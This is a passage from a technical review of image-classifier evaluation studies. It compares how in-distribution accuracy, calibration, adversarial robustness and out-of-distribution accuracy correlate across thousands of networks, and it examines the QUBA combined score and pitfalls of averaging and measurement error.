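Wenzel and colleagues conclude that the rising line is not the typical case. This is right if we count pairs, largely because SVIRO supplies more than half of them, but it is much less clear if we count tasks, since five of the ten mostly have a rising line and two more have it on some pairs.

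Wenzel and colleagues rejected the explanation that a vertical line means the ID test is too easy to distinguish good networks from bad ones. If some designs were better but the ID test could not detect the difference, the same designs should rank highest on every OOD dataset, but the order looked largely random from pair to pair. This can still be consistent with the success of held-out data, because the held-out score tracks a single fine-tuned network across several OOD datasets, and that network may do consistently well even if its design has no general advantage.

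Wenzel and colleagues never observed a falling line, in which higher ID accuracy systematically went with lower OOD accuracy. Some methods for handling new domains assume this trade-off because the most accurate networks are thought to rely most on misleading features of the training images, as in the cow and camel example from the previous section. The researchers accept that such cases may exist, but suspect they are uncommon in test sets not designed to produce them.

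The plots show only networks that were fine-tuned in full on complete datasets, while the rank correlations also include networks in which only the head was retrained. A task can therefore show no clear trend in the plots and still have a clear correlation between ID and OOD error.

### Where calibration changes sign

The correlation between ID calibration and OOD accuracy changed direction between tasks. Better-calibrated networks were more accurate on OOD images in Terra Incognita but less accurate in FMoW, and both correlations were strong. The correlation for demographic disparity also changed sign between these two tasks.

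The low average for ECE is thus at least partly due to opposite relations cancelling out. For a developer this is hardly better than no relation, because choosing a network by its calibration requires knowing the direction of the relation in advance. Finding the direction takes labelled OOD images, and a developer who has those can measure accuracy on them directly.

Wenzel and colleagues do not explain the reversal. The settings that raised accuracy on FMoW may also have made the networks overconfident, as happened to the network Guo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, whereas accuracy and calibration improved together on Terra Incognita. The FMoW result also comes from only one pair of datasets, compared with 12 pairs for Terra Incognita.

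The type of shift mattered for other scores too. Wenzel and colleagues labelled each dataset as real or artificial (sketches, clip art and simulated scenes). Scores on corrupted images predicted OOD accuracy better for networks fine-tuned on artificial images and tested on real ones than for the reverse. A study of only one direction could easily have reached a different view of how useful synthetic corruptions are.

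### Training choices that moved several scores at once

The grid also shows how changes in training affect the scores. The next table gives the average improvement from augmentation, apparently in percentage points. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Training images | Test images | Classification error | Adversarial error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
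| All | ID | 0.11* | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| All | OOD | 1.99 | 2.13 | 2.52 |
| 100 per class | ID | −0.22* | 0.71 | 0.58* |
| 100 per class | OOD | 1.34 | 1.88 | 2.12 |
| 10 per class | ID | 2.10 | 3.36 | 1.33 |
| 10 per class | OOD | 2.34 | 2.96 | 1.12 |

Augmentation improved all three scores on OOD images at every training set size. With the full training set, it also reduced classification error on corrupted images by 6.63 points. This was by far the largest effect, probably because augmentation exposes a network to altered images during training.

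This is consistent with the weak correlation between ID calibration and OOD error, because augmentation can improve both on average while most of the differences between networks come from other settings that affect each measure separately. The calibration result deserves some caution because versions of the paper report different findings. One reports that augmentation harms calibration, especially on OOD images, whereas the October 2022 version reports the improvements shown in the table.

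Fine-tuning the whole network was usually best when all the training images were available. With only ten images per class, retraining just the head was better on 40% of the tasks. Wenzel and colleagues suggest that retraining just the head keeps the network closer to what it learned from ImageNet, which helps when there are few new images.

Average error also differed between designs. DeiT had 10.1% on ID images and 36.4% on OOD images, while DenseNet169 had 14.5% and 44.3%. The nine designs rank in almost the same order on both averages, with a rank correlation of about 0.99. This is much higher than the average correlation of 0.49 within pairs, because averaging over many pairs removes most of the variation that a developer with one task would face. The results for the separate tasks show that these averages also count every pair equally, so SVIRO influences them more than the other nine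 tasks together.

### Conclusions and caveats in the paper

Wenzel and colleagues advise developers concerned about shifted data to focus on in-distribution accuracy and to test on held-out out-of-distribution data where they can. They see little risk that a large pre-trained network will overfit the fine-tuning data and perform poorly on other data, and they advise against choosing a smaller network to improve performance under shift. They also recommend that researchers adjust every robustness comparison for classification error and test methods in many settings, because no method was best in all of them.

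Wenzel and colleagues do not claim to have explained the differences between architectures. Each network came with its own pre-training procedure, and sometimes its own pre-training data, so an advantage after fine-tuning may have come from the architecture or the pre-training. ViT-B was pre-trained on more images than DeiT or Swin and still did worse than both. Wenzel and colleagues take this as a reason for more research on architecture, but say that isolating its effect would need dedicated experiments.

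Wenzel and colleagues also acknowledge that even a study of this size cannot cover every design, metric and training setting. They ran each configuration only once, so the results don't show how much a network's scores would change with another random seed. They instead averaged over many experiments, usually more than 100. This reduces noise in the overall figures, but less so in results for single tasks, such as the negative correlation on FMoW.

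## Joint evaluations of published ImageNet models

Wenzel and colleagues trained their own networks, which let them vary the settings one by one. Scoring networks that other groups have already published takes less compute and brings in newer designs and training methods. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse and colleagues scored 326 published ImageNet models.

### Nine scores for 326 models

The study covers nine quality dimensions, which do not include NLL. Five are accuracy, calibration error and robustness to attacks, corruptions and OOD images. The others are class balance (how evenly accuracy and confidence are spread over the classes), object focus (how little the decisions depend on the background), shape bias (how much the model relies on shape instead of texture) and the number of parameters. Hesse and colleagues used most models as published, so the calibration error of these models includes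 any error in the scale of their logits.

The combined calibration error is the geometric mean of two binned errors, ordinary ECE with 15 bins and the adaptive calibration error (ACE). ACE is computed by sorting the images by their predicted probability for each class and dividing them into 15 equally full ranges. The gaps between predicted probability and observed frequency are then averaged over all ranges and classes. ACE is very small because most of the 1,000 classes receive a probability near zero on most images. With an ECE of 0.05 and an ACE of 0.0001, the combined error is 0.0022. A published value of 0.0045 therefore does not mean that confidence and accuracy differ by half a percentage point.

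The three robustness scores are accuracies divided by clean accuracy. OOD robustness is measured on five sets of images that are far from ordinary photographs, including sketches, stylised pictures, edge drawings and silhouettes. Adversarial robustness is measured under FGSM and ten-step PGD attacks with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, and the score is the geometric mean of the two relative accuracies. A model that keeps 40% of its accuracy under FGSM and 10% under PGD therefore scores 0.20. Under adversarial error, an image would be a failure if either attack succeeded, so this model's relative robust accuracy could be no higher than 0.10.

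### What the correlation matrix shows

The table gives Spearman's coefficient across all 326 models. An asterisk marks values that are not significant at the 5% level.

| | Accuracy | Adversarial robustness | Corruption robustness | OOD robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 0.44 | | | |
| Corruption robustness | 0.62 | 0.01* | | |
| OOD robustness | 0.35 | −0.08* | 0.80 | |
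| Calibration error | −0.12 | 0.07* | 0.08* | 0.25 |

More accurate models tended to keep a larger share of their accuracy under attack, but adversarial robustness was not significantly related to calibration or to the other two kinds of robustness.

Hesse and colleagues are inconsistent about how calibration error relates to accuracy. In one passage they report that the two are negatively correlated, and in another that calibration error correlates significantly only with OOD robustness, class balance and shape bias. The appendix that lists the values for their correlation figure supports the first passage, with a coefficient of −0.12 for accuracy and a p-value of 0.03. The correlation is still very weak, and nine dimensions form 36 pairs, so one or two p-values below 0.05 would be expected by chance even if all the pairs were unrelated.

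The positive correlation between OOD robustness and calibration error means that the models that did best on sketches and silhouettes tended to be worse calibrated. A small group of models may account for much of this correlation. At least 19 vision-language models (the type that includes CLIP) have both a relative OOD accuracy above 1 and a calibration error above 0.028, several times the average. If 19 of the 326 models had the 19 highest values on both measures, they would create a correlation of about 0.16 even if the other 307 showed no relation.

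The relations between these measures also differ by architecture. Among convolutional networks, models with higher adversarial robustness tended to have lower corruption and OOD robustness, while among transformers they tended to have higher robustness of both kinds. Calibration error rose with accuracy among convolutional networks and fell among transformers, though neither trend was significant. A coefficient near zero for the whole collection can therefore hide opposite relations within it, as averaging over tasks did in the fine-tuning study.

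### Matched pairs in which the scores separate

Hesse and colleagues also compared models that have the same or nearly the same design but differ in training. Each entry below gives the average without the training change, then with it. An asterisk again marks differences that are not significant at the 5% level.

| Change | Pairs | Accuracy | Adversarial robustness | OOD robustness | Calibration error |
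|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 11 | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.60 → 0.63* | 0.0056 → 0.0068* |
| Vision-language training | 24 | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.18 → 0.10* | 0.56 → 1.00 | 0.0044 → 0.0337 |
| Larger training set (transformers) | 16 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.21 → 0.17* | 0.61 → 0.69* | 0.0046 → 0.0027 |
| Self-supervised start, full fine-tuning | 25 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.58 → 0.73 | 0.0034 → 0.0045* |
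| A1 training recipe | 19 | 0.79 → 0.80* | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.52 → 0.31 | 0.0044 → 0.0030* |

Adversarial training more than quadrupled relative accuracy under attack but lowered clean accuracy by 8 points. The evidence that it worsened calibration is weak, with a p-value between 0.1 and 0.2. OOD robustness appears to improve only because the measure divides OOD accuracy by clean accuracy, which fell. Multiplying the average ratios by average clean accuracy gives an OOD accuracy of about 0.49 for the ordinary models and 0.47 for the adversarially trained ones, so adversarial training doesn't help someone who needs correct labels on sketches.

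Grabinski and colleagues reported better calibration for adversarially trained ImageNet networks. When Hesse and colleagues repeated that comparison on three similar pairs of models, the average ECE was 0.27 for the ordinary models and 0.09 for the robust ones. They attributed the disagreement with their main results to the small pool of models. But their main results include two of the same three designs, and there adversarial training raises the combined calibration error from 0.0021 to 0.0037 for ResNet50 and from 0.0023 to 0.0027 for a wide residual network. The choice of models can't explain why the result reverses for the same designs. Either ECE and the combined error rank these models differently, or the two analyses used different versions of the ordinary networks.

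### Why the vision-language models look so badly calibrated

Vision-language training produced the study's widest separation between accuracy and calibration, nearly doubling relative OOD accuracy while raising calibration error almost eightfold. The accuracy gain is hard to dispute, since 14 of the 15 models with the highest absolute OOD accuracy were vision-language models. Their training data probably included many sketches and drawings, which may have helped, but the best of them reached 0.87, compared with only 0.79 for the best other model trained on a very large collection.

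The calibration half probably reflects the scale of the logits. Consider a classifier that is right 80% of the time but chooses each class by a tiny margin, so that all 1,000 classes receive a probability of about 0.001. Its ECE is then about 0.80. For ACE, each class has 50 images among the 50,000 in the test set, and each of the 15 ranges holds about 3,333 images. If all 50 fall into the top range, the class frequency there is 0.015 and the gap is 0.014. In the other 14 ranges the gap is 0.001. The average gap is 0.0019, and the combined error is

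$$\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.0019} \approx 0.039$$

The vision-language model SigLIP-L/16 has an accuracy of 0.80 and a published error of 0.0384. Other models in the group match the calculation about as well.

Vision-language models of this kind measure how similar an image is to each class name and normally multiply the similarities by a large learned number before the softmax. Leaving out that number would flatten the probabilities without changing the predicted class. The evaluation may have left it out. This is an inference from the published figures, but it would also explain why the vision-language models did so well on class balance, because confidences that are all close to 0.001 hardly vary between classes. It is also consistent with Minderer and colleagues' earlier finding that the original CLIP was fairly well calibrated. If the inference is right, fitting one temperature per model would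 remove most of the eightfold difference and might reverse it.

### Attack strength and the A1 recipe

The A1 recipe trains a network for 600 epochs with strong augmentation and a different loss, but never shows it an attacked image. A1 models score 0.47 for adversarial robustness, close to the 0.52 of adversarially trained models, and Hesse and colleagues suggest that the recipe moves the decision boundaries further from the images. Their own check with AutoAttack casts doubt on this explanation, because the A1 models score 0.05 on it and the adversarially trained ones 0.68.

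AutoAttack is stronger than FGSM and PGD, so the adversarially trained models can only have scored higher against it because it ran with a smaller budget, probably the usual 4/255 for ImageNet. The A1 models' scores still collapsed, so FGSM and PGD must have missed most of these models' failures, much as they do when a network's gradients are uninformative. The apparent benefit of self-supervised pre-training also disappeared, as both groups scored 0.07.

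The A1 recipe and its two shorter variants account for 57 of the 326 models, enough to lower the correlation between adversarial and corruption robustness. On average, these models have high adversarial scores but corruption robustness of about 0.05, compared with 0.50 for comparable ordinary models. Hesse and colleagues also ran the analysis on a pool that excluded these recipes and was close to the one Liu and colleagues had studied. In that pool, adversarial robustness correlated at 0.65 with corruption robustness and at 0.69 with OOD robustness.

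Some of the corruption scores themselves look doubtful. Three sizes of RegNet-Y, a convolutional design, all with ordinary training, score 0.52, 0.02 and 0.60 from smallest to largest. A score of 0.02 implies an accuracy below 2% averaged over all of ImageNet-C, including its mildest corruptions, for a model with 79% accuracy on clean images. An error in preparing the images for that model seems more likely than a real weakness. The positive correlation between accuracy and adversarial robustness is more reliable, since it remained significant when AutoAttack replaced the weaker attacks.

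### QUBA, a single score for all nine dimensions

A developer who has to pick one model needs some way to weigh nine numbers. Adding them up makes no sense, because calibration errors are in the thousandths and parameter counts in the millions. Averaging ranks treats a tiny lead and a huge one alike, and the ranks shift whenever someone adds a model. Hesse and colleagues propose the QUBA score (Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy), which expresses each result as a distance from the average model:

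$$\text{QUBA} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i\,\frac{s_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the model's score on dimension $i$, $w_i$ is the weight, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation over the collection, computed without the top and bottom 10%. Calibration error and parameter count enter with a minus sign. By default, the three robustness scores have a weight of 1/3 each, object focus and shape bias 1/2 each, and every other dimension 1, so the weights add up to 6.

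The calculation for ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, runs as follows.

| Dimension | Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Deviation (positive is better) | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.11 | −0.09 | 1/3 | −0.03 |
| Corruption robustness | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 1/3 | 0.19 |
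| OOD robustness | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.15 | −0.07 | 1/3 | −0.02 |
| Calibration error | 0.0034 | 0.0045 | 0.0027 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Class balance | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Object focus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1/2 | 0.00 |
| Shape bias | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 1.13 | 1/2 | 0.56 |
| Parameters (millions) | 86 | 55 | 43 | −0.72 | 1 | −0.72 |

The contributions add up to 1.22, and dividing by 6 gives the published value of 0.20, which puts ViT-B/16 in 124th place. The top model, EVA02-B/14, has a value of 1.08.

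Anyone can score a new model without changing the scores of earlier ones, and can give calibration more weight if they care more about it. The ranking also depends little on which models are used to calculate the mean values. When Hesse and colleagues recalculated the means from five random samples of 100 models, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.97.

The ranking is much less stable when the measure changes. When AutoAttack replaces FGSM and PGD, only adversarially trained models remain in the top five. Nearly all other models score close to zero, so the standard deviation of adversarial robustness shrinks from 0.11 to 0.03. An adversarially trained Swin-B scores 0.74, which is 23 standard deviations above the mean of 0.04. Adversarial robustness therefore contributes 1.3 of the model's total score of 1.39, despite its low weight. Hesse and colleagues regard this as a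 reason not to use AutoAttack in their benchmark, but it is at least as good a reason to distrust a standardised average when most models fail a test completely.

The default weights also imply trade-offs that few users would choose. Dropping from average adversarial robustness to none lowers a model's score as much as adding 25 million parameters. CLIP-L/14 ranks 243rd with a score of −0.65, mostly because it has 427 million parameters. Its score would be about 0.9 if parameter count were excluded. SigLIP-L/16 loses 2.1 points for calibration alone, possibly because of a missing scale factor. Hiera-B-Plus ranks second overall because its unusually high class balance offsets a calibration error three standard deviations worse than average. That error matters to developers who rely on the model's confidence.

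### Two other ways of combining scores

Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, avoided ImageNet as a test and used three tasks from WILDS: wildlife cameras, satellite images and tissue slides. They evaluated more than 500 models, 234 of them published earlier. Their reliability score is a plain average of five numbers between 0 and 1:

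- accuracy on ID images
- accuracy under shift, divided by ID accuracy
- accuracy under AutoAttack at 3/255, divided by ID accuracy
- one minus twice the ECE, averaged over ID and shifted images
- the ability to recognise images from outside the task altogether

Without standardisation, measures with a wider spread affect the total more. For example, lowering ECE from 0.10 to 0.05 everywhere raises the total by 0.02, while raising relative accuracy under attack from 0.1 to 0.5 raises it by 0.08.

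Corso and colleagues found the five numbers largely independent, with a few exceptions that seemed specific to one dataset. Adversarial training clearly helped against attacks, slightly lowered accuracy and had no consistent effect on calibration. Starting from a pre-trained network raised the total on the wildlife task by more than 0.1, and the best models with augmentation gained about 0.08, mostly from better calibration. The researchers varied the training settings at random and focused on the best results, so a typical run may gain less.

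Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, combined results on five types of test image instead of combining different kinds of score. The types are clean images, corrupted images, attacked images, images of unknown classes, and unrecognisable images such as noise. The classifier may reject an image when its confidence falls below a threshold, set so that it accepts 95% of the clean images it classifies correctly. A decision is correct if the classifier accepts and correctly labels an image, or rejects one that it would have mislabelled. For example, if it accepts and correctly labels 10 of 100 attacked images and rejects 30 that it would have mislabelled, it scores 40% on that type. The final result is the average of the scores on the five types.

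The networks almost always did worst on attacked or unrecognisable images, even when trained with methods believed to give the best robustness available. Spratling concludes that a benchmark without these image types would miss the main weaknesses. His measure depends on confidence only through how well it separates right decisions from wrong ones. Halving every confidence would also halve the threshold and leave the result unchanged, even if the classifier became badly calibrated.

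### Agreement with the fine-tuning study

The four joint studies differ in nearly every choice that could affect a correlation.

| Study | Models | Test task | Calibration | Attack | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenzel and colleagues | Over 31,000, fine-tuned from nine designs | 36 datasets in ten tasks | ECE, ID and OOD | APGD, Euclidean, 0.001 and 0.02 | Yes |
| Hesse and colleagues | 326, mostly as published | ImageNet and variants | ECE and ACE, ID only | FGSM and PGD, maximum norm, 8/255 | No |
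| Corso and colleagues | Over 500, partly published | Three WILDS tasks | ECE, ID and shifted | AutoAttack, maximum norm, 3/255 | No |
| Spratling | A small selection | Seven training datasets | None | AutoAttack, both norms | No |

The fine-tuning study and the ImageNet study nevertheless agree on some results. In both, more accurate models tended to do better on shifted images and had a weak tendency to be better calibrated on ID images. Relations involving calibration also changed direction between groups in both studies. Corso and colleagues add that adversarial training does not reliably improve or worsen calibration.

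The studies disagree most clearly about corruptions. Wenzel and colleagues found that adversarial error strongly predicted error on corrupted images, while the coefficient in the ImageNet study is 0.01. One reason is that dividing by clean accuracy removes much of what the two errors have in common. Another is the mix of training recipes, since the fine-tuned networks included neither adversarial training nor the A1 recipe. The attacks also differed in size. Shifting every colour value in a 224 × 224 pixel image by 8/255 is a change with a Euclidean norm of 12.2, about 600 times the larger budget in the fine-tuning study. The ImageNet study's attack defeats most ordinary networks, whereas the fine-tuning study tested how networks respond to barely measurable changes.

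## What a joint evaluation cannot show

Measuring several scores on the same networks removes one source of disagreement between studies. The correlations between the scores still depend on the attack size, how results are combined, the amount of test data and the choice of networks.

### Attacks that barely change the images

Wenzel and colleagues found that adversarial error told them nothing about OOD error that ID classification error had not already told them. Their larger attack had a Euclidean budget of 0.02. If the 150,528 colour values of a 224 × 224 pixel image run from 0 to 1, spreading the budget evenly changes each value by

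$$\frac{0.02}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.00005$$

This is about 0.013 of one grey level, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. The smaller budget, 0.001, allows less than a thousandth of a grey level.

For the linear classifier from the section on adversarial error, a perturbation within a Euclidean budget of 0.02 lowers the gap between the logits by at most 0.08, compared with 23.6 for the attack of 4/255. A perturbation within the Euclidean budget can therefore change a decision only if the confidence is below about 0.52.

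Adversarial error is classification error plus the share of images that a network misclassifies only under attack. If that share is small for every network, the two errors rank the networks almost identically. Suppose classification error has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across networks, and the share has a standard deviation of 1 point and is uncorrelated with classification error. The correlation between the two errors is then $5/\sqrt{26} = 0.98$, so adjusting for one leaves little variation in the other. If a larger attack raised the share's standard deviation to 5 points, the correlation would be 0.71.

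All of this depends on the scale of the colour values, which neither the paper nor the guide to the released *Assaying Out-of-Distribution Inspector* states. If the attack ran on images after the usual normalisation for ImageNet networks, the budget would be even smaller, at about 0.003 of a grey level per value. If 0.02 were the typical change to each value, the attack would shift values by about five grey levels, and ordinary networks would misclassify nearly every image. Their adversarial errors would hardly differ, which fits poorly with the strong link between adversarial error and classification error in the factor analysis. The small budget is therefore more likely, but confirming it would require the attack code.

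The augmentation results do show that adversarial error was not identical to classification error. With 100 training images per class, augmentation lowered average adversarial error on ID images by 0.71 points but raised classification error by 0.22 points, so the gap between them shrank by 0.93 points. Because the gap cannot be negative, it must have been at least 0.93 points without augmentation, which means the attack caused extra mistakes on at least 0.93% of the images for those networks.

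The result thus holds for very weak attacks on ordinarily trained networks. The broader conclusion, that attacks are a poor model of natural shifts, needs support from studies with larger perturbation budgets. Taori and colleagues provided some support in 2020, and Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation between adversarial and out-of-distribution robustness at a budget of 8/255.

### How averaging and pooling mislead

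The next table shows invented results for five networks on two datasets.

| Network | Dataset 1, ID ECE | Dataset 1, OOD error | Dataset 2, ID ECE | Dataset 2, OOD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 12% | 11% | 46% |
| B | 2% | 10% | 12% | 48% |
| C | 3% | 18% | 13% | 40% |
| D | 4% | 14% | 14% | 44% |
| E | 5% | 16% | 15% | 42% |

The rank correlation between ECE and OOD error is 0.6 on dataset 1 and −0.6 on dataset 2. Their average is 0, the same as if the scores were unrelated on both datasets. A developer should prefer the better-calibrated networks for data like dataset 1 but avoid them for data like dataset 2.

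Pooling the two datasets is worse, because it can show a rising trend that neither dataset contains. Ranking all ten rows together gives a correlation of 0.76, because every network has a higher ECE and a higher error on dataset 2. If the OOD errors on dataset 1 were instead 16, 18, 10, 14 and 12, the correlation would be −0.6 on both datasets, but the pooled correlation would still be 0.61.

Wenzel and colleagues computed their correlations without pooling, but their averages can still hide strong relations, as the opposite results for calibration on Terra Incognita and FMoW show. The results for each task are also averages, and those for SVIRO combine 90 pairs. Averaging is less of a concern for ID classification error, because it was the strongest ID predictor in every task.

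The factor analysis pooled the datasets, and its interpretation also depends on the choice of rotation. Suppose classification error has loadings of 0.9 and 0.1 on two factors, and ECE has loadings of 0.1 and 0.9. Each score then seems to have its own factor. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees changes the loadings to 0.71 and −0.57 for classification error and 0.71 and 0.57 for ECE, so both scores load equally on the first factor. The implied correlation between the scores is 0.18 both before and after the rotation.

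Wenzel and colleagues tried other standard rotations, but these are only a partial check because they typically favour solutions in which each score has few large loadings. Saying that calibration has "its own" factor is a convenient way to describe the correlations, but it adds no evidence beyond them.

### Measurement error in the scores

Random error in a score weakens its correlation with everything else. Suppose each observed score is the network's true score plus an error unrelated to the other quantities. The errors add nothing to the covariance between two scores, but they increase the variance of each. Let the reliability $r$ of a score be the share of its observed variance that comes from real differences between networks. The observed correlation is then

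$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}$$

If the true correlation is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.4 for ECE and 0.95 for classification error, the observed correlation is $0.6 \times \sqrt{0.38} = 0.37$. The formula is exact for linear correlations and a reasonable approximation for rank correlations.

ECE is likely to be less reliable than classification error, even apart from its binning problems, because networks often differ less in ECE than in accuracy. For networks with about 90% accuracy tested on 1,000 images, the sampling error in accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.95 points. If a network is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE is its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so the sampling error in ECE is about the same size. If the true classification errors have a standard deviation of 3 points across networks and the true ECEs have a standard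 deviation of only 1 point, the reliabilities are 0.91 for classification error and 0.53 for ECE.

Estimation error could therefore explain part of the apparent independence of calibration. But random error pulls correlations towards zero, so it does not explain strong correlations of opposite sign, such as those on Terra Incognita and FMoW. Correcting for it would also leave the relation in the ImageNet study weak. Even with reliabilities as low as 0.4 and 0.95, the correlation of −0.12 between accuracy and calibration error would correspond to a true value of only −0.19, and a test set of 50,000 images should make the scores more reliable than that.

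When ECE and classification error are computed on the same images, their sampling errors are also correlated. A sample with more difficult images raises both scores for an overconfident network, which makes the correlation between them look stronger. This problem does not arise when ECE is measured on ID images and classification error on OOD images.

Measurement error can also distort the adjustment for ID error. ID error and held-out OOD error may both be imperfect measures of a single quality of the network that determines OOD error. Adjusting for ID error then leaves part of that quality in the residuals, so held-out error correlates with them. If ID error has a reliability of 0.5 and held-out error 0.8, this correlation is $\sqrt{(1 - 0.5) \times 0.8} = 0.63$, even though held-out error contains no information specific to the shift. With an ID reliability of 0.95, it is 0.20. The problem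 is greatest where ID errors are nearly equal. On Camelyon17, for example, the average ID errors of the nine designs ranged from 2.2% to 4.1%, with standard errors of 0.7 to 1.6 points.

This raises a question about the most useful finding of Wenzel and colleagues, that held-out OOD data add substantial information. The results for corrupted images are somewhat reassuring. If errors in measuring ID performance were the main cause of that finding, classification error on corrupted images should also have seemed informative, but its adjusted score was only 0.01. The comparison is imperfect because the corrupted images are copies of the ID test images and share part of their sampling error.

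Researchers can estimate reliability by splitting the test images in half at random, computing each score on both halves and correlating the results across networks. A correlation close to 1 means the score ranks the networks consistently. This takes almost no computation once the networks' outputs are saved.

### Falling trends that the choice of networks can hide

Wenzel and colleagues never saw higher ID accuracy systematically accompany lower OOD accuracy in their 172 pairs. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this pattern on Camelyon17, one of the ten tasks Wenzel and colleagues used.

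They started from ten copies of DenseNet-121, each pre-trained with a different random seed. They retrained only the last layer of each copy, using ten further seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Among classifiers built on the same pre-trained copy, those with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. Most of the variation came from the number of passes, and ID accuracy varied only within a narrow range.

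Teney and colleagues covered a wider range by training 24 final layers at a time with a penalty for relying on the same features. The penalty grows as the gradients of the layers' largest logits point in more similar directions. Across these classifiers, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point, then fell as ID accuracy rose further.

Teney and colleagues then kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten pre-trained copies together. The falling trends disappeared, and the plot showed the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported for Camelyon17. Large differences in OOD accuracy between copies hid the smaller, consistent trend within each.

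The earlier study had little chance of finding that pattern because it trained every network for either 10 or 100 passes. Its preliminary search had covered 3, 10, 100 and 1,000 passes, but the researchers kept the settings that performed best, which removed the shortest and longest runs. Teney and colleagues also cite work by Andreassen and colleagues, who found that early in fine-tuning, pre-trained networks have higher OOD accuracy than the usual line predicts. They found that the networks return to the line later, so a sample of fully trained networks would miss the earlier stage.

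In the cow and camel example, OOD accuracy can rise or fall as ID accuracy rises, depending on whether the background is still a better guide than shape in the new domain. A classifier that uses only shape is right 75% of the time everywhere, and one that uses only the background is right 90% of the time on ID images. If a network uses the background on a share $s$ of the images and shape on the rest, its ID accuracy is $75 + 15s$ per cent. If the background is right 80% of the time in a new domain, OOD accuracy is $75 + 5s$ per cent, so it rises with ID accuracy. If the background is right only 60% of the time, OOD accuracy is $75 - 15s$ per cent, so it falls as ID accuracy rises.

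*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* derives a related condition: benchmarks lack the strong positive correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy when the misleading relations reverse or become weak enough in the OOD data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks contain no harmful shift of this kind. If they are right, a survey of such benchmarks will mostly find positive correlations, whether or not they hold in deployment.

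Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns between ID and OOD accuracy on four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds, which combines pictures of birds with land or water backgrounds. They trained standard networks with several common methods, using ten seeds for each, and recorded accuracy after every pass over the training data. On Waterbirds, the pass with the highest ID accuracy was typically not the one with the highest OOD accuracy, so a developer who used ID accuracy to decide when to stop training would typically have kept a network that was worse on the shifted images.

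These results show that falling trends occur in practice, but not how common they are. The trends on Camelyon17 covered a narrow range of ID accuracy and became obvious only with networks trained to differ from one another. Waterbirds was built to contain a misleading background, and Wenzel and colleagues had limited their claim to test sets not chosen adversarially. Their advice to maximise ID accuracy remains a sensible default for a developer without OOD images, who cannot tell where OOD accuracy starts to fall. A developer who has such images should use them to decide when to stop training as well as which network to choose.

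### Opposite trends inside one test set

Averaging can hide disagreement between groups of images as well as between datasets. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a gradient-based search method, OODSelect, to divide standard OOD test sets into subsets. On several widely used benchmarks, they found coherent subsets on which networks with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. Some of these subsets made up more than half of the test set.

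OOD accuracy can rise with ID accuracy overall while falling on some of the OOD images. Suppose that when ID accuracy rises by 10 points, accuracy rises by 15 points on one half of the OOD images and falls by 3 points on the other half. Overall OOD accuracy then rises by 6 points. The network with higher ID accuracy is better on average but worse for a user whose images resemble the second half.

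*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article from MIT's Institute for Medical Engineering and Science, outlines the method. Salaudeen trained thousands of models on data from one setting, applied them to data from another, and looked for images that the most accurate models got wrong. The researchers also separated the images that models misclassified most, so that they would not mistake merely difficult images for evidence of a misleading relation.

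A search of this kind can find patterns in noise. Among thousands of images, the best networks will misclassify some by chance, and a subset of those images will show a falling trend for the same networks. The trend is convincing only if it also appears in networks that were not used to choose the subset. The paper's preprint described the overall positive correlation as "often" an artefact of combining different kinds of images, but the published abstract says only that it "can be" one.

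Even a clear rising line for a pair of datasets in Wenzel and colleagues' results does not guarantee that a more accurate network is better on every group of OOD images. The other scores can also miss differences between groups. A network that is overconfident on one half of the OOD images and underconfident on the other can have a low ECE overall, and a network can have a low average adversarial error even if attacks nearly always succeed on one group of images.

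### Why correlations do not predict the effect of training

A correlation between two scores across networks does not show how one score will change if a developer improves the other. For example, even if ECE and classification error had a correlation of 0.9, lowering ECE by temperature scaling would not lower classification error.

Changing a model to improve one measure can worsen another, even when the two are positively correlated across models. Among the 326 models in the ImageNet study, accuracy and adversarial robustness had a correlation of 0.44, but in the matched pairs, adversarial training raised robustness and lowered accuracy. The positive correlation probably comes from other differences, such as better designs or more training data, that improve both. A developer who used it to predict the effect of adversarial training would wrongly expect accuracy to rise.

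Such hidden causes are hard to remove when comparing published models, because architecture, pre-training data and training method usually change together. Wenzel and colleagues acknowledge this problem for their nine pre-trained networks. Their DeiT model, which had the lowest average error, was distilled, meaning it was trained partly to match another network's predictions. It was also the base size, while the Swin model was the small size. DeiT's lead of one percentage point over Swin on ID images could therefore come from distillation, size or architecture.

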